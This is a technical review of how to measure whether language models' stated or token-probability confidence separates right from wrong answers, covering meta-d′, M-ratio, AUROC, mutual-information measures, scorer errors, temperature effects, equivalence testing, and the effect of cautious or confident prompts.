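An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the type-1 evidence allows. In a simulation, Maniscalco and Lau gave an observer a d′ of 2 and added noise, as large as the spread of the evidence, after the answer but before the rating. Meta-d′ was 1.07, for an M-ratio of about 0.53. They stress that different mechanisms could produce the same figure, so one can't tell from a low M-ratio alone where information was lost. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if more evidence arrives between the answer and the rating.

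Whether to divide at all depends on the purpose. Take two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their ratings are equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the second observer's ratings leave out much of the available evidence. Someone deciding which answers to check needs the undivided value. A developer who wants to know whether a model could report its confidence better, given what it already knows, needs the ratio. (If two prompts produce identical answers, d′ is the same for both, and dividing by it can't change which one comes out ahead.)

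### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on three two-way tasks

Servajean and Servajean argue that almost all studies of how well language models' confidence separates right from wrong answers have ignored type-1 performance. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on the sentiment task described earlier, using 20,000 sentences. They also used two other tasks, with 10,000 sentences each, in which the models decided whether a sentence came from speech or writing and whether a sentence was missing a "the".

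| Model | Task | Type-1 d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
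| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1. AUROC tends to rise with type-1 d′ across the nine rows (rank correlation 0.9).

GPT-5's M-ratio barely changes between the sentiment and speech-or-writing tasks, but its AUROC drops from 0.87 to 0.73, which on its own would suggest a serious decline in its ability to recognize its own errors. Difficulty probably doesn't account for the whole drop. An ideal observer with a meta-d′ of 2 and finely graded ratings would have an AUROC of about 0.80, as in the sentiment example, which is still higher than GPT-5's 0.73. The models used the full five-point scale only on sentiment, so ties between ratings are a likely cause of the rest.

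AUROC and M-ratio can also rank a pair of cases in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.67), while Mistral on speech or writing has the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69). Servajean and Servajean found both differences statistically significant and present the case as a shortcoming of AUROC. That criticism seems a little too strong, since DeepSeek's meta-d′, before dividing by d′, is also higher (2.25 against 1.77). Its ratings on sentiment separate right answers from wrong ones better than Mistral's do on speech or writing, though not as well as DeepSeek's very high d′ would allow.

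When the three models did the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions. The models' d′ values were fairly close on two of the tasks, and on the third, GPT-5 was ahead on both AUROC and M-ratio anyway.

### M-ratio has biases of its own

The M-ratio should stay the same when only task difficulty or the general level of confidence changes. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked this for 17 measures, using six large datasets of people's two-choice perceptual decisions. To test the effect of confidence level, he recoded each person's ratings to lean higher or lower. This left the answers and the evidence behind them the same, so a pure measure of discrimination would not have changed.

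The table gives the average effects as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| AUROC divided by the value that theory predicts | −0.39 | 0.09 |

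Dividing by d′ removes most of the dependence on difficulty and slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ overcorrects much more, and Rahnev advises against it.

For prompt experiments, the effect of higher ratings is more worrying. A prompt that only raises ratings could increase the M-ratio a little, and a cautious prompt could lower it, even if discrimination doesn't change. Rahnev suggests repeating such analyses with meta-noise, an estimate of how much noise corrupts the ratings, because a general rise in confidence biases that estimate in the opposite direction.

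Favouring one of the two answers had no reliable effect on any of the 17 measures, but this test included only ten people. Prompts can also move a language model's type-1 criterion (c) a long way. When Servajean and Servajean warned GPT-5 about the risk of one answer, c reached −1.43 on the missing-"the" task.

Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default for two-way choices, since no alternative was clearly better on every test. He advises aiming for a d′ above 1 (roughly 69% accuracy), because dividing by a number near zero makes the ratio unstable. He also advises collecting at least 100 trials per person, since with only 50, estimates from the odd and even trials correlated at 0.42 on average. Language model studies can easily collect 100 trials or more. His advice to use a single level of difficulty is harder to follow, because benchmark questions vary a great deal. Mixing difficulties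 inflates the ratio, so the M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may be somewhat too high.

### Open questions offer no two-way choice

The first step of the meta-d′ procedure, calculating d′ from type-1 hits and false alarms, is impossible for a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" The model can reply with any name, so there are no positive and negative cases to tell apart.

Cacioli originally worked around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, with bins of token-probability confidence as the ratings. But d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their ratio, the M-ratio, has to be close to 1. It moves away from 1 when the two distributions of evidence differ in width. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios ranked the models almost exactly as the z-ROC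 slopes did (rank correlation 0.95). He withdrew the M-ratio analysis and replaced it.

Servajean and Servajean write that one can apply meta-d′ to open questions by relabelling the responses as correct or incorrect, though some of its assumptions may then be untenable. Cacioli makes a stronger objection, that even if the evidence were perfectly normal and equally spread, the ratio would be 1 for every model, however informative its confidence.

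*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes meta-d′ as applying only to two-way choices. Its researchers ask the model each question directly, then ask whether it knows the answer, and calculate type-2 d′ from the yes-or-no replies. Type-2 d′ is well defined for open questions, but it still depends on question difficulty and assumes that the two distributions have the same width.

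The withdrawn measure has already spread. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites Cacioli's earlier comparison of knowledge domains on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. The paper proposes finding the domain where a model's confidence is least efficient and training the model only on that domain. If the diagnosis uses M-ratios from open questions, a developer could end up choosing training data based on the slope of the z-ROC.

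### Mutual information as a replacement

Cacioli's replacement measures how much a confidence report reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when only the model's accuracy p is known. It is largest when half the answers are right. I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the confidence reduces this uncertainty on average. The ratio of I to H runs from 0, when confidence gives no information about correctness, to 1, when it is enough to tell every right answer from every wrong one.

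In the earlier example with 600 right answers out of 1,000, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Knowing whether the model was confident under the neutral prompt reduces it to 0.88 bits, so meta-I₂ᵣ is about 0.09. The real gain in discrimination raises meta-I₂ᵣ to 0.26, and the loss lowers it to 0.03.

A raw estimate of mutual information is always a little too high, because even meaningless confidence bins differ slightly in accuracy by chance. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, which destroys any link with correctness. The average estimate from the shuffled data measures how much apparent information comes from chance, and he subtracted it from each raw estimate. The estimates for all four models he tested on TriviaQA were well above the shuffled values (p < 0.001).

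The measure needs no type-1 choice and assumes no particular shape for the evidence, but it still depends on the criterion. In the 1,000-answer example, the pure criterion shift raises it from 0.09 to 0.11, for the same reason that AUROC rises with two-value reports. It also has no sign, so a model that was consistently more confident in its wrong answers could get a high score. An evaluator should first check that accuracy rises with confidence, as Cacioli did.

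A more basic limitation is that dividing by the entropy corrects for accuracy only in a narrow sense. The observers with hard and easy sentences at the start of this section score 0.04 and 0.13 on meta-I₂ᵣ, although both base their confidence on exactly the evidence they used to answer. Their M-ratios would be equal. Cacioli calls meta-I₂ᵣ a measure of metacognitive efficiency, but it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty as the M-ratio is meant to. In his data it also ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did on both question sets, so using AUROC would have led to the same conclusions.

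### How a marking error produced a finding

With the new measure, meta-I₂ᵣ, Cacioli at first found that less accurate models had more informative confidence. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I₂ᵣ was −1.00. The data were 224,000 answers from four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on 8,000 questions at seven sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is).

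The cause was largely the automatic scorer's trouble with long answers. It accepted only answers that matched or closely resembled one on a list. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli then changed the scorer to accept any answer that contained a listed one. The table shows the TriviaQA results at temperature 1.

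| Model | Accuracy, old scorer | Accuracy, new scorer | Meta-I₂ᵣ, old scorer | Meta-I₂ᵣ, new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Most of the change comes from Mistral, whose confidence went from most informative to third most informative. This may be because its longer answers also had different token probabilities. Confidence would then partly predict whether the scorer recognized an answer, and the calculation would count this as information about correctness.

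After the correction, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions, the other question set. The original result was already fragile because it depended on Mistral being 0.1 percentage points less accurate than Llama-3-8B-Base, and because four models fall into a perfect inverse order by chance one time in 24. Testing each model on more questions could not have helped with either problem.

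In a further check, 18.4% of the answers the new scorer still rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences between models remain uncertain. After the correction, Gemma's confidence was still the least informative on TriviaQA, and all four models' confidence was still least informative on science and technology.

Confidence was also useful for choosing which answers to keep. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Gemma gained less but was still more accurate. A developer choosing between the two for a system that may decline to answer should compare the accuracy of the answers each would keep, which no measure of discrimination gives on its own.

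### Choosing a measure

Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases, and lucky guesses lower their AUROC. Suppose a model knows half the answers, guesses the rest at random and is confident exactly when it knows, so its self-knowledge is perfect. On open questions, where a random guess is almost never right, its AUROC is 1. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right but get low confidence, and AUROC falls to 0.90. With two options, it falls to 0.83. AUROC values from different question formats are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

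Turning each multiple-choice item into a two-way choice is one way to make an M-ratio possible. Liu and colleagues' method, Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, does this and then divides a confidence-based sensitivity by the task sensitivity, much as the M-ratio does. The result applies to the two-way version of the task, where a guess is more likely to be correct, and may not carry over to the original questions.

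The table lists suitable measures for each of the three kinds of task. When reports take only two values, type-2 d′ should accompany AUROC, for the reasons given in the previous section.

| Task | Both conditions have the same answers | The answers, questions or models differ | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | Type-2 AUROC | M-ratio, with AUROC and accuracy alongside | M-ratio is unstable when d′ is below 1 and rises slightly with general confidence |
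| Multiple choice | Type-2 AUROC | AUROC, with accuracy and the number of options; M-ratio only after conversion to two-way choices | Lucky guesses lower the highest AUROC a model can reach |
| Free answers | Type-2 AUROC, with d_a and the z-ROC slope | AUROC or meta-I₂ᵣ, with accuracy, on questions of similar difficulty; no M-ratio | The scorer may miss more right answers from one model than from another |

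## How must an experiment be built to isolate a shift in the threshold?

Two prompts are easiest to compare when the model gives the same answers under both. But a prompt that changes a model's stated confidence usually changes some of its answers too. The hit rate and false-alarm rate then come from a different set of answers under each prompt, so d′ can change even if the model judges any given answer as it did before.

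### How changed answers distort d′

In the earlier example, the model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and is confident in 540 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens to d′ when a new prompt changes some of the answers.

| Effect of the new prompt on the answers | Right | Wrong | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
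| The model corrects 40 errors it was not confident in, and stays unconfident in them | 640 | 360 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100 right answers turn into careless errors, all without confidence | 500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.33 |

When the model corrects 40 errors, its confident-or-not mark is the same as before on every one of the 1,000 questions. Yet d′ falls by almost half, because 40 unconfident answers have moved from the wrong set to the right set. The careless errors have the opposite effect: accuracy drops to 50% and d′ rises to 1.33, since the new errors are easy to spot. (Both values of d′ are accurate descriptions of the new sets of answers. The mistake would be to conclude that the prompt had changed how well the model judges a given answer.)

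*LLMs as Signal Detectors* shows how much the choice of wrong answers matters. Cacioli compared the probability that models assigned to the dataset's correct answers with the probability they assigned to wrong ones. For the same models and correct answers, d_a was about zero in most conditions when the wrong answers were the models' own errors, and between 1.7 and 3.4 when they were drawn at random. A model's own errors are hard to separate from correct answers because models generate answers to which they assign high probability.

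An evaluator who already has data from two prompts can reduce the effect of changed answers by keeping only the questions that got the same answer under both. The two prompts then have the same set of right answers and the same set of wrong ones. But these are probably the questions on which the model had the strongest evidence, so the result may not hold for the others.

### What happened when temperature was the criterion

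Cacioli designed *LLMs as Signal Detectors* to test whether sampling temperature produces a pure criterion shift. Temperature T changes how a model turns its raw scores for the possible next tokens, ℓ, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out, while the raw scores for a given text stay the same. This is a little like paying a human observer to be more or less cautious, which moves the threshold without changing the evidence. Cacioli therefore preregistered the prediction that AUROC would stay constant to within 0.016 from temperature 0.1 to 1.0 while c changed steadily. He also recognized that the comparison is imperfect, because temperature can change the answer itself, whereas a human observer judges the same stimulus whatever the payment.

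Three models each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. These are the results for the TriviaQA questions.

| Model | AUROC at T = 0.1 | AUROC at T = 1.0 | AUROC at T = 2.0 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
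| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The prediction of a pure shift failed. AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 over the full range of temperatures and both question sets. Within the registered range it rose by less (0.035 to 0.093 on TriviaQA), but still by more than twice the allowed 0.016.

Accuracy also fell, from 59.2% to 33.6% for Llama-3-8B-Base. The models had not become better at recognizing their mistakes. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to the way temperature spreads out the scores. As with the careless errors in the example above, this could happen because a high temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, and wrong answers from unlikely tokens have low scores.

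The movement in c does not necessarily mean that the models' policy about claiming confidence changed, because the models never classified their answers as confident or not. Cacioli divided the scores into 20 bins, kept the bin edges the same at every temperature, and calculated c from where the answers fell, so the answers moved past fixed cutoffs. The direction was also the reverse of what the analogy suggested. The paper describes low temperature as the conservative setting, but c was lowest there.

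Cacioli later reanalyzed the same answers, added a fourth model, and replaced AUROC as the main measure with meta-I₂ᵣ, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy fell for all four models, but meta-I₂ᵣ varied by no more than 0.025 for three of them and by 0.101 for Llama-3-8B-Base. Those figures used the old, faulty labels, but meta-I₂ᵣ was still nearly flat for three of the four models after he corrected them.

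The two analyses give different impressions of whether temperature changes discrimination. Most of their underlying answers are the same, so the later analysis is not a failed replication of the first. They differ in the range of temperatures, the measure, how the scores are grouped and, in the final version, the labels. The later analysis leaves out the extreme temperatures, where the first found part of its rise in discrimination. "Nearly flat" is also a loose standard, since a change of 0.025 would be about a sixth of Gemma's value at temperature 1 under the old labels.

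The grouping of the scores may matter more than either paper suggests. At temperature 1 on TriviaQA, the first paper gives Mistral an AUROC of 0.713, while an early version of the second gives 0.855, before any correction of the labels. The first used bins of equal width. If most of a model's scores crowd into a few such bins, many right and wrong answers tie, which lowers AUROC. Crowding should be worst at low temperatures, where the model picks its most probable tokens, so fewer ties could account for some of the rise with temperature. (Against this, the first paper describes AUROC as robust to the choice of bins.)

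The first paper's labels come from a scorer that missed 30% of the right answers in a hand check, and Cacioli does not appear to have revised the paper. Cacioli argues that these errors cannot affect comparisons between temperatures because the same questions produce the same wordy answers at each one. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion that temperature changes the answers.

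Temperature seems to be a poor tool for moving only the criterion. The answers changed in both analyses, so how temperature affects a model's judgment of a fixed answer remains unknown.

### The same answers read in different contexts

Kim and Kang removed this problem by holding the answers constant. Five open models answered questions from four datasets, which gives 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. In one context this text was the bare question, and in another it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

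Other researchers had compared verbalized and token-probability confidence to find out which is better. Kim and Kang wanted to know how much the result depends on the method of measurement. On average, the context changed the gap in ECE between the two scores by 0.287, about as much as the gap itself in the bare context (0.304). It changed the gap in AUROC by 0.189, more than the original gap of 0.145. The 95% intervals for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. In eight settings under each measure, the better score clearly switched.

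Here the change in AUROC cannot come from changed answers. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 in the bare context to 0.757 in the original prompt, and it rose in all 20 settings. Relabelling the scores without changing their order cannot change AUROC, so the context must have changed how the token score ranks the answers, which is a real change in discrimination. This result does not show whether stated confidence would change in the same way, because Kim and Kang held it constant.

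ECE was less consistent. The token score was usually too low in the bare context and always too high in the original prompt, so which of the two gave the better ECE depended on accuracy. The original prompt did better in eight of the ten settings where more than half the answers were right, and in none of the settings where fewer than half were right.

Most of the change in the average AUROC gap came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed the gap only from 0.134 to 0.153, both in favour of stated confidence. Adding the short-guess instruction took it to −0.019, and the full confidence prompt took it to −0.055. Using the short-guess instruction as the baseline would have made the effect of asking for confidence look much smaller, at 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no clear switches.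 "A prompt that doesn't mention confidence" is therefore too vague a description of a control condition, and Kim and Kang ask researchers to publish the full prompt.

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about whether discrimination improved. *Not One Belief* (2026) covers conversations in which a user tries to persuade a model. After the persuasion, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, which suggests better discrimination, but the AUROC of the answer's likelihood fell from about 0.85 to 0.630, which suggests worse discrimination.

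### A design with fixed answers

An experiment on stated confidence can borrow Kim and Kang's central idea and vary the confidence prompt while holding the answers fixed.

1. **Collect the answers once.** Ask every question under a neutral prompt and store the exact text of each answer. The questions should be hard enough to give plenty of wrong answers, because a model that gets 95% right leaves little to measure the false-alarm rate with.

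2. **Ask for confidence in the stored answers under each prompt.** Use a fresh conversation each time, so that one rating cannot influence the next. The confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* is a usable template, and it also forbids any reasoning before the rating. Everything except the instruction under test has to stay the same, including who appears to have given the answer. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests of six models, that alone changed stated confidence by 18 percentage points on average, with a range from 1.5 points to 35. The wording of the answer matters as well. When Kim and Kang swapped one accepted form of a correct answer for a more standard form, stated confidence rose by 11 points. Putting a model's own answer back unchanged moved its confidence by at most 2 points on average in any setting, which suggests that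 the procedure itself does little harm.

3. **Use graded ratings and check that the model uses the grades.** The ROC curve and its slope require several levels, but *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 that rested on the 3% to 13% of ratings below the maximum. With 1,000 answers, that could mean as few as 30 informative ratings.

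4. **Compare the conditions question by question.** Draw questions at random with replacement, calculate the measure under both prompts on that same draw, and record the difference. Several thousand repetitions give an interval for the difference. This paired bootstrap removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. A neutral paraphrase makes a good extra condition, since Meyer and colleagues found that rewording alone moved some answers across a cutoff.

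5. **Correct for rates of 0 and 1 in every condition.** The log-linear correction keeps d′ finite, but the result then depends on the number of questions. If a model is confident in all 600 right answers and 380 of 400 wrong ones, the corrected d′ is 1.51. With 60 out of 60 and 38 out of 40, which are the same proportions, it is 0.85. When a prompt pushes ratings this close to the ceiling, a change in d′ shouldn't carry the argument.

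6. **Check a sample of the labels by hand.** Fixed answers have the same labels under both prompts, but wrong labels can still distort the comparison.

7. **Decide in advance how small a change in discrimination counts as none.** Without this figure, the experiment can find a change in discrimination but can never show that there wasn't one.

The correctness labels need more than a quick check of a few answers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that label errors unrelated to the confidence score pull AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any confidence method. If label errors and confidence both depend on something else, such as answer length, some methods look better or worse than they are. When Santilli and colleagues marked answers by their word overlap with a reference, using answer length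 as the confidence score did competitively well, but it came last when another language model judged correctness. The language-model judges agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Santilli and colleagues still advise checking any such judge against people on a new task.

Even random label errors can make a pure threshold shift look like a slight change in discrimination as well. Suppose a scorer marks 60 of the 600 right answers as wrong, regardless of confidence. In the earlier example of a pure shift, d′ should be 1.03 under both prompts. With the bad labels, it is 0.93 under the neutral prompt and 0.87 under the cautious one. With enough questions, an evaluator would find a statistically reliable loss of discrimination even though none occurred.

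### How precisely 1,000 answers measure d′

The uncertainty in d′ comes from the uncertainty in its two rates. If n_R is the number of right answers and n_W the number of wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n_R · φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n_W · φ(z(F))²) ]

where φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The height is small in the tails, so rates near 0 or 1 make d′ less precise.

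With 600 right and 400 wrong answers, the standard error of d′ is 0.094 under the neutral prompt (H = 0.90, F = 0.60) and 0.087 under the pure shift (H = 0.60, F = 0.22). If the two conditions are independent, their variances add, so the difference in d′ has a standard error of 0.128 and a 95% interval of about ±0.25.

Rating the same answers under both prompts gives a more precise comparison than rating independent sets. The interval for the change in d′ shrinks to about ±0.19 in the most favourable case, where every answer rated confident under the cautious prompt was also rated confident under the neutral one. With only 60 right and 40 wrong answers, comparing independent sets gives an interval of about ±0.80, which is most of the original d′.

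The criterion, c, can be measured more precisely than d′. Its standard error is half as large, so 1,000 independent answers per condition are enough to estimate a difference in c to within about ±0.13, which is much smaller than the shift of 1.03 in the example. An experiment can therefore show clearly that c moved and still leave it unclear whether d′ did.

### Showing that discrimination stayed the same

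To claim a pure shift is to claim that the criterion changed and that discrimination didn't. An ordinary significance test can support the first claim. A non-significant result doesn't establish the second, though researchers are often tempted to use it that way.

A non-significant change in d′ doesn't show that a prompt shifted only the threshold, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real loss of discrimination. If a cautious prompt lowers d′ from 1.03 to 0.83, a test at the usual 5% level with 1,000 independent answers per prompt would detect the loss only about a third of the time. With 100 answers per prompt, the test would miss even a drop to 0.51 about three times in four.

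*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for a developer who wants to show that a compressed model is as good as the original. Its registered plan does not count a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence. The paper instead uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the change could be as low as the negative margin, the other whether it could be as high as the positive margin, and both must reject to conclude equivalence. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie inside the margins.

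For the 1,000 independent answers above, that interval is ±0.21 around the observed difference. An evaluator who set a margin of ±0.10 could not show equivalence even if the observed difference were zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when d′ truly doesn't change, the evaluator would need about 14,000 answers per prompt, or about 8,000 with pairing in the favourable case. It is feasible to collect that many answers from a language model, but checking each label still takes as much work.

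The margin should ideally be the smallest change that would matter to someone using the reports. A change of 0.10 in d′, starting from 1.03, corresponds to about 0.02 in AUROC. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points for a quality score out of 100. This is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. The paper also repeats the tests with margins of 5 and 7. Cacioli's margin of 0.016 came from a simulation, which is also defensible because he fixed it before seeing the data.

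After the results were in, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated the smallest margin that each would have satisfied, but it describes these figures only as bounds on how large an effect could be. One replication with 33 items would have needed a margin of 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper advises reading that result as inconclusive. A prompt experiment is likewise inconclusive if its interval for d′ contains zero but extends beyond the margin.

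A small change in d′ can be statistically distinguishable from zero and still be within the margin. With 100,000 answers, d′ might fall by 0.04 with an interval that excludes zero. By the standard set in advance, that still counts as a criterion shift for practical purposes, but the evaluator should also report the 0.04 drop.

### What fixed answers leave out

Fixing the answers excludes any effect the prompt has on how the model reaches them. A cautious instruction might make a model check its arithmetic and detect when two methods disagree. Both the answers and the confidence could then improve for users, but the fixed-answer design would show neither improvement if the checking happens before the answer. Kim and Kang state a similar limit to their own study, which isolates the score of one answer and does not compare two complete prompting systems.

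The length of a model's reasoning may also affect its ratings. *Verbal Confidence Saturation* reports that longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence in 409 answers from one small model (rank correlation −0.41, and −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty). This is only a correlation, and difficulty may still explain part of it. But if longer reasoning does lower confidence, the effect of a prompt that encourages it could be mistaken for the effect of a plain request for caution.

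To recover some of what is lost with a single fixed set of answers, an evaluator can collect one set under each prompt and then ask for confidence in both sets under both prompts. Changing only the confidence prompt shows its effect on how the model judges an answer, and changing only the answer set shows the effect of the different answers. Kim and Kang ran a version of this with token scores and found that the two effects interacted. In the bare context, answers from two different prompts had nearly the same average score. Under the confidence prompt, the answers that prompt had produced scored 0.187 higher than the answers from the other prompt. If stated confidence behaves similarly, a prompt's effect on the ratings will depend on which prompt produced the answers, and an experiment with only one fixed set will not detect this.

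## What happens when a prompt tells the model to sound cautious or confident?

A blunt enough instruction can greatly lower a model's stated confidence. It is much less clear whether the instruction also helps the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. In nearly all the experiments on tone below, the model generated new answers under each prompt, but isolating a shift in the threshold requires keeping the answers fixed.

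### Four instructions and a neutral prompt

The SteerConf experiments provide the most detailed figures. In the first version of that work, *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared a neutral prompt with four instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 (70 billion parameters) on seven benchmarks, accessing the two GPT models between August 2024 and February 2025. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

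The published effects of single instructions are for GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning, and the table averages them over the seven benchmarks. Changes are in percentage points from the neutral prompt (one point of AUROC is 0.01), and lower ECE is better.

| Instruction | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Range of AUROC changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | −17.1 | +6.2 | −1.5 to +28.6 |
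| Cautious | −0.8 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.8 to +10.9 |
| Confident | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −2.4 to +4.9 |
| Very confident | +1.9 | +2.3 | +0.6 | −3.1 to +6.0 |

Only the very cautious prompt changed GPT-3.5's confidence much, apparently because of its explicit instruction to give low ratings. Both cautious prompts contain warnings about important decisions and confident errors, but the very cautious one adds an instruction to be very cautious and to rate nearly every answer low. That addition accounts for about 19 of the 20 points by which confidence fell.

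The very confident prompt contains the opposite instruction, but GPT-3.5's confidence scores were already too high to rise much. The milder confident prompt lowered them slightly. Zhou and colleagues argue that an earlier study found almost no effect from such prompts because it used only mild ones.

The large improvement in ECE is weak evidence of better discrimination. GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident, so lowering all its confidence reports would have reduced ECE by a similar amount. The next table shows the effect of the very cautious instruction on each benchmark. The AUROC for that instruction is the neutral value plus the published change. The last column gives results for the full SteerConf method, which combines the reports from all five prompts.

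| Benchmark | Change in mean confidence | Change in ECE | AUROC, neutral | AUROC, very cautious | AUROC, five prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −26.0 | −22.7 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Dates | −25.3 | −26.7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Business ethics | −20.5 | −17.3 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Law | −17.7 | −15.6 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Commonsense strategy | −16.9 | −13.2 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
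| Object counting | −16.9 | −15.1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Sports | −14.7 | −9.3 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

On four of the seven benchmarks, AUROC moved by less than two points while confidence fell by 15 to 25. That looks like a criterion shift, although GPT-3.5's discrimination was already too low on all of them to fall much.

The average gain of 6.2 points comes almost entirely from object counting and business ethics, and without those two it is 0.6. The business ethics benchmark has only 100 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly six points. The plain cautious prompt also raised AUROC on that benchmark by 10.9 points, although mean confidence changed by only 0.04. More cautious reporting is very unlikely to have caused that gain, and chance or changed answers seem more likely.

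The combined method does better than the very cautious prompt on every benchmark, but its gains come partly from repetition rather than tone. It multiplies the mean of the five confidence values, μ, by the share of prompts that produced the most common answer and by 1/(1 + σ/μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the five values. This last factor shrinks when the values disagree. A model that gives different answers to the same question is often wrong, and asking five times reveals those differences however the prompts are worded. On arithmetic, the very cautious prompt alone reached an AUROC of 0.59, while the combination reached 0.83.

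The combination raised average AUROC from 0.58 to 0.69 for GPT-4 and from 0.51 to 0.61 for LLaMA 3. These figures don't show how a cautious instruction alone would affect either model.

### Why AUROC jumped on object counting

The 29% improvement reported for object counting is best read as 29 percentage points, from about 0.50 to 0.79. This could have happened because the model monitored its errors better, its reports were no longer stuck at 100%, or its answers changed.

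With the neutral prompt, both models reported nearly constant confidence, at about 100%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 58.1% of the counting questions right and had an ECE of 41.8 points. When a model is overconfident throughout, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so its mean confidence must have been about 99.9%. LLaMA 3 had an accuracy of 91.3% and an ECE of 8.7 points, which gives a mean confidence of 100%. Constant reports always give an AUROC of 0.5, and the measured values were 0.501 and 0.500.

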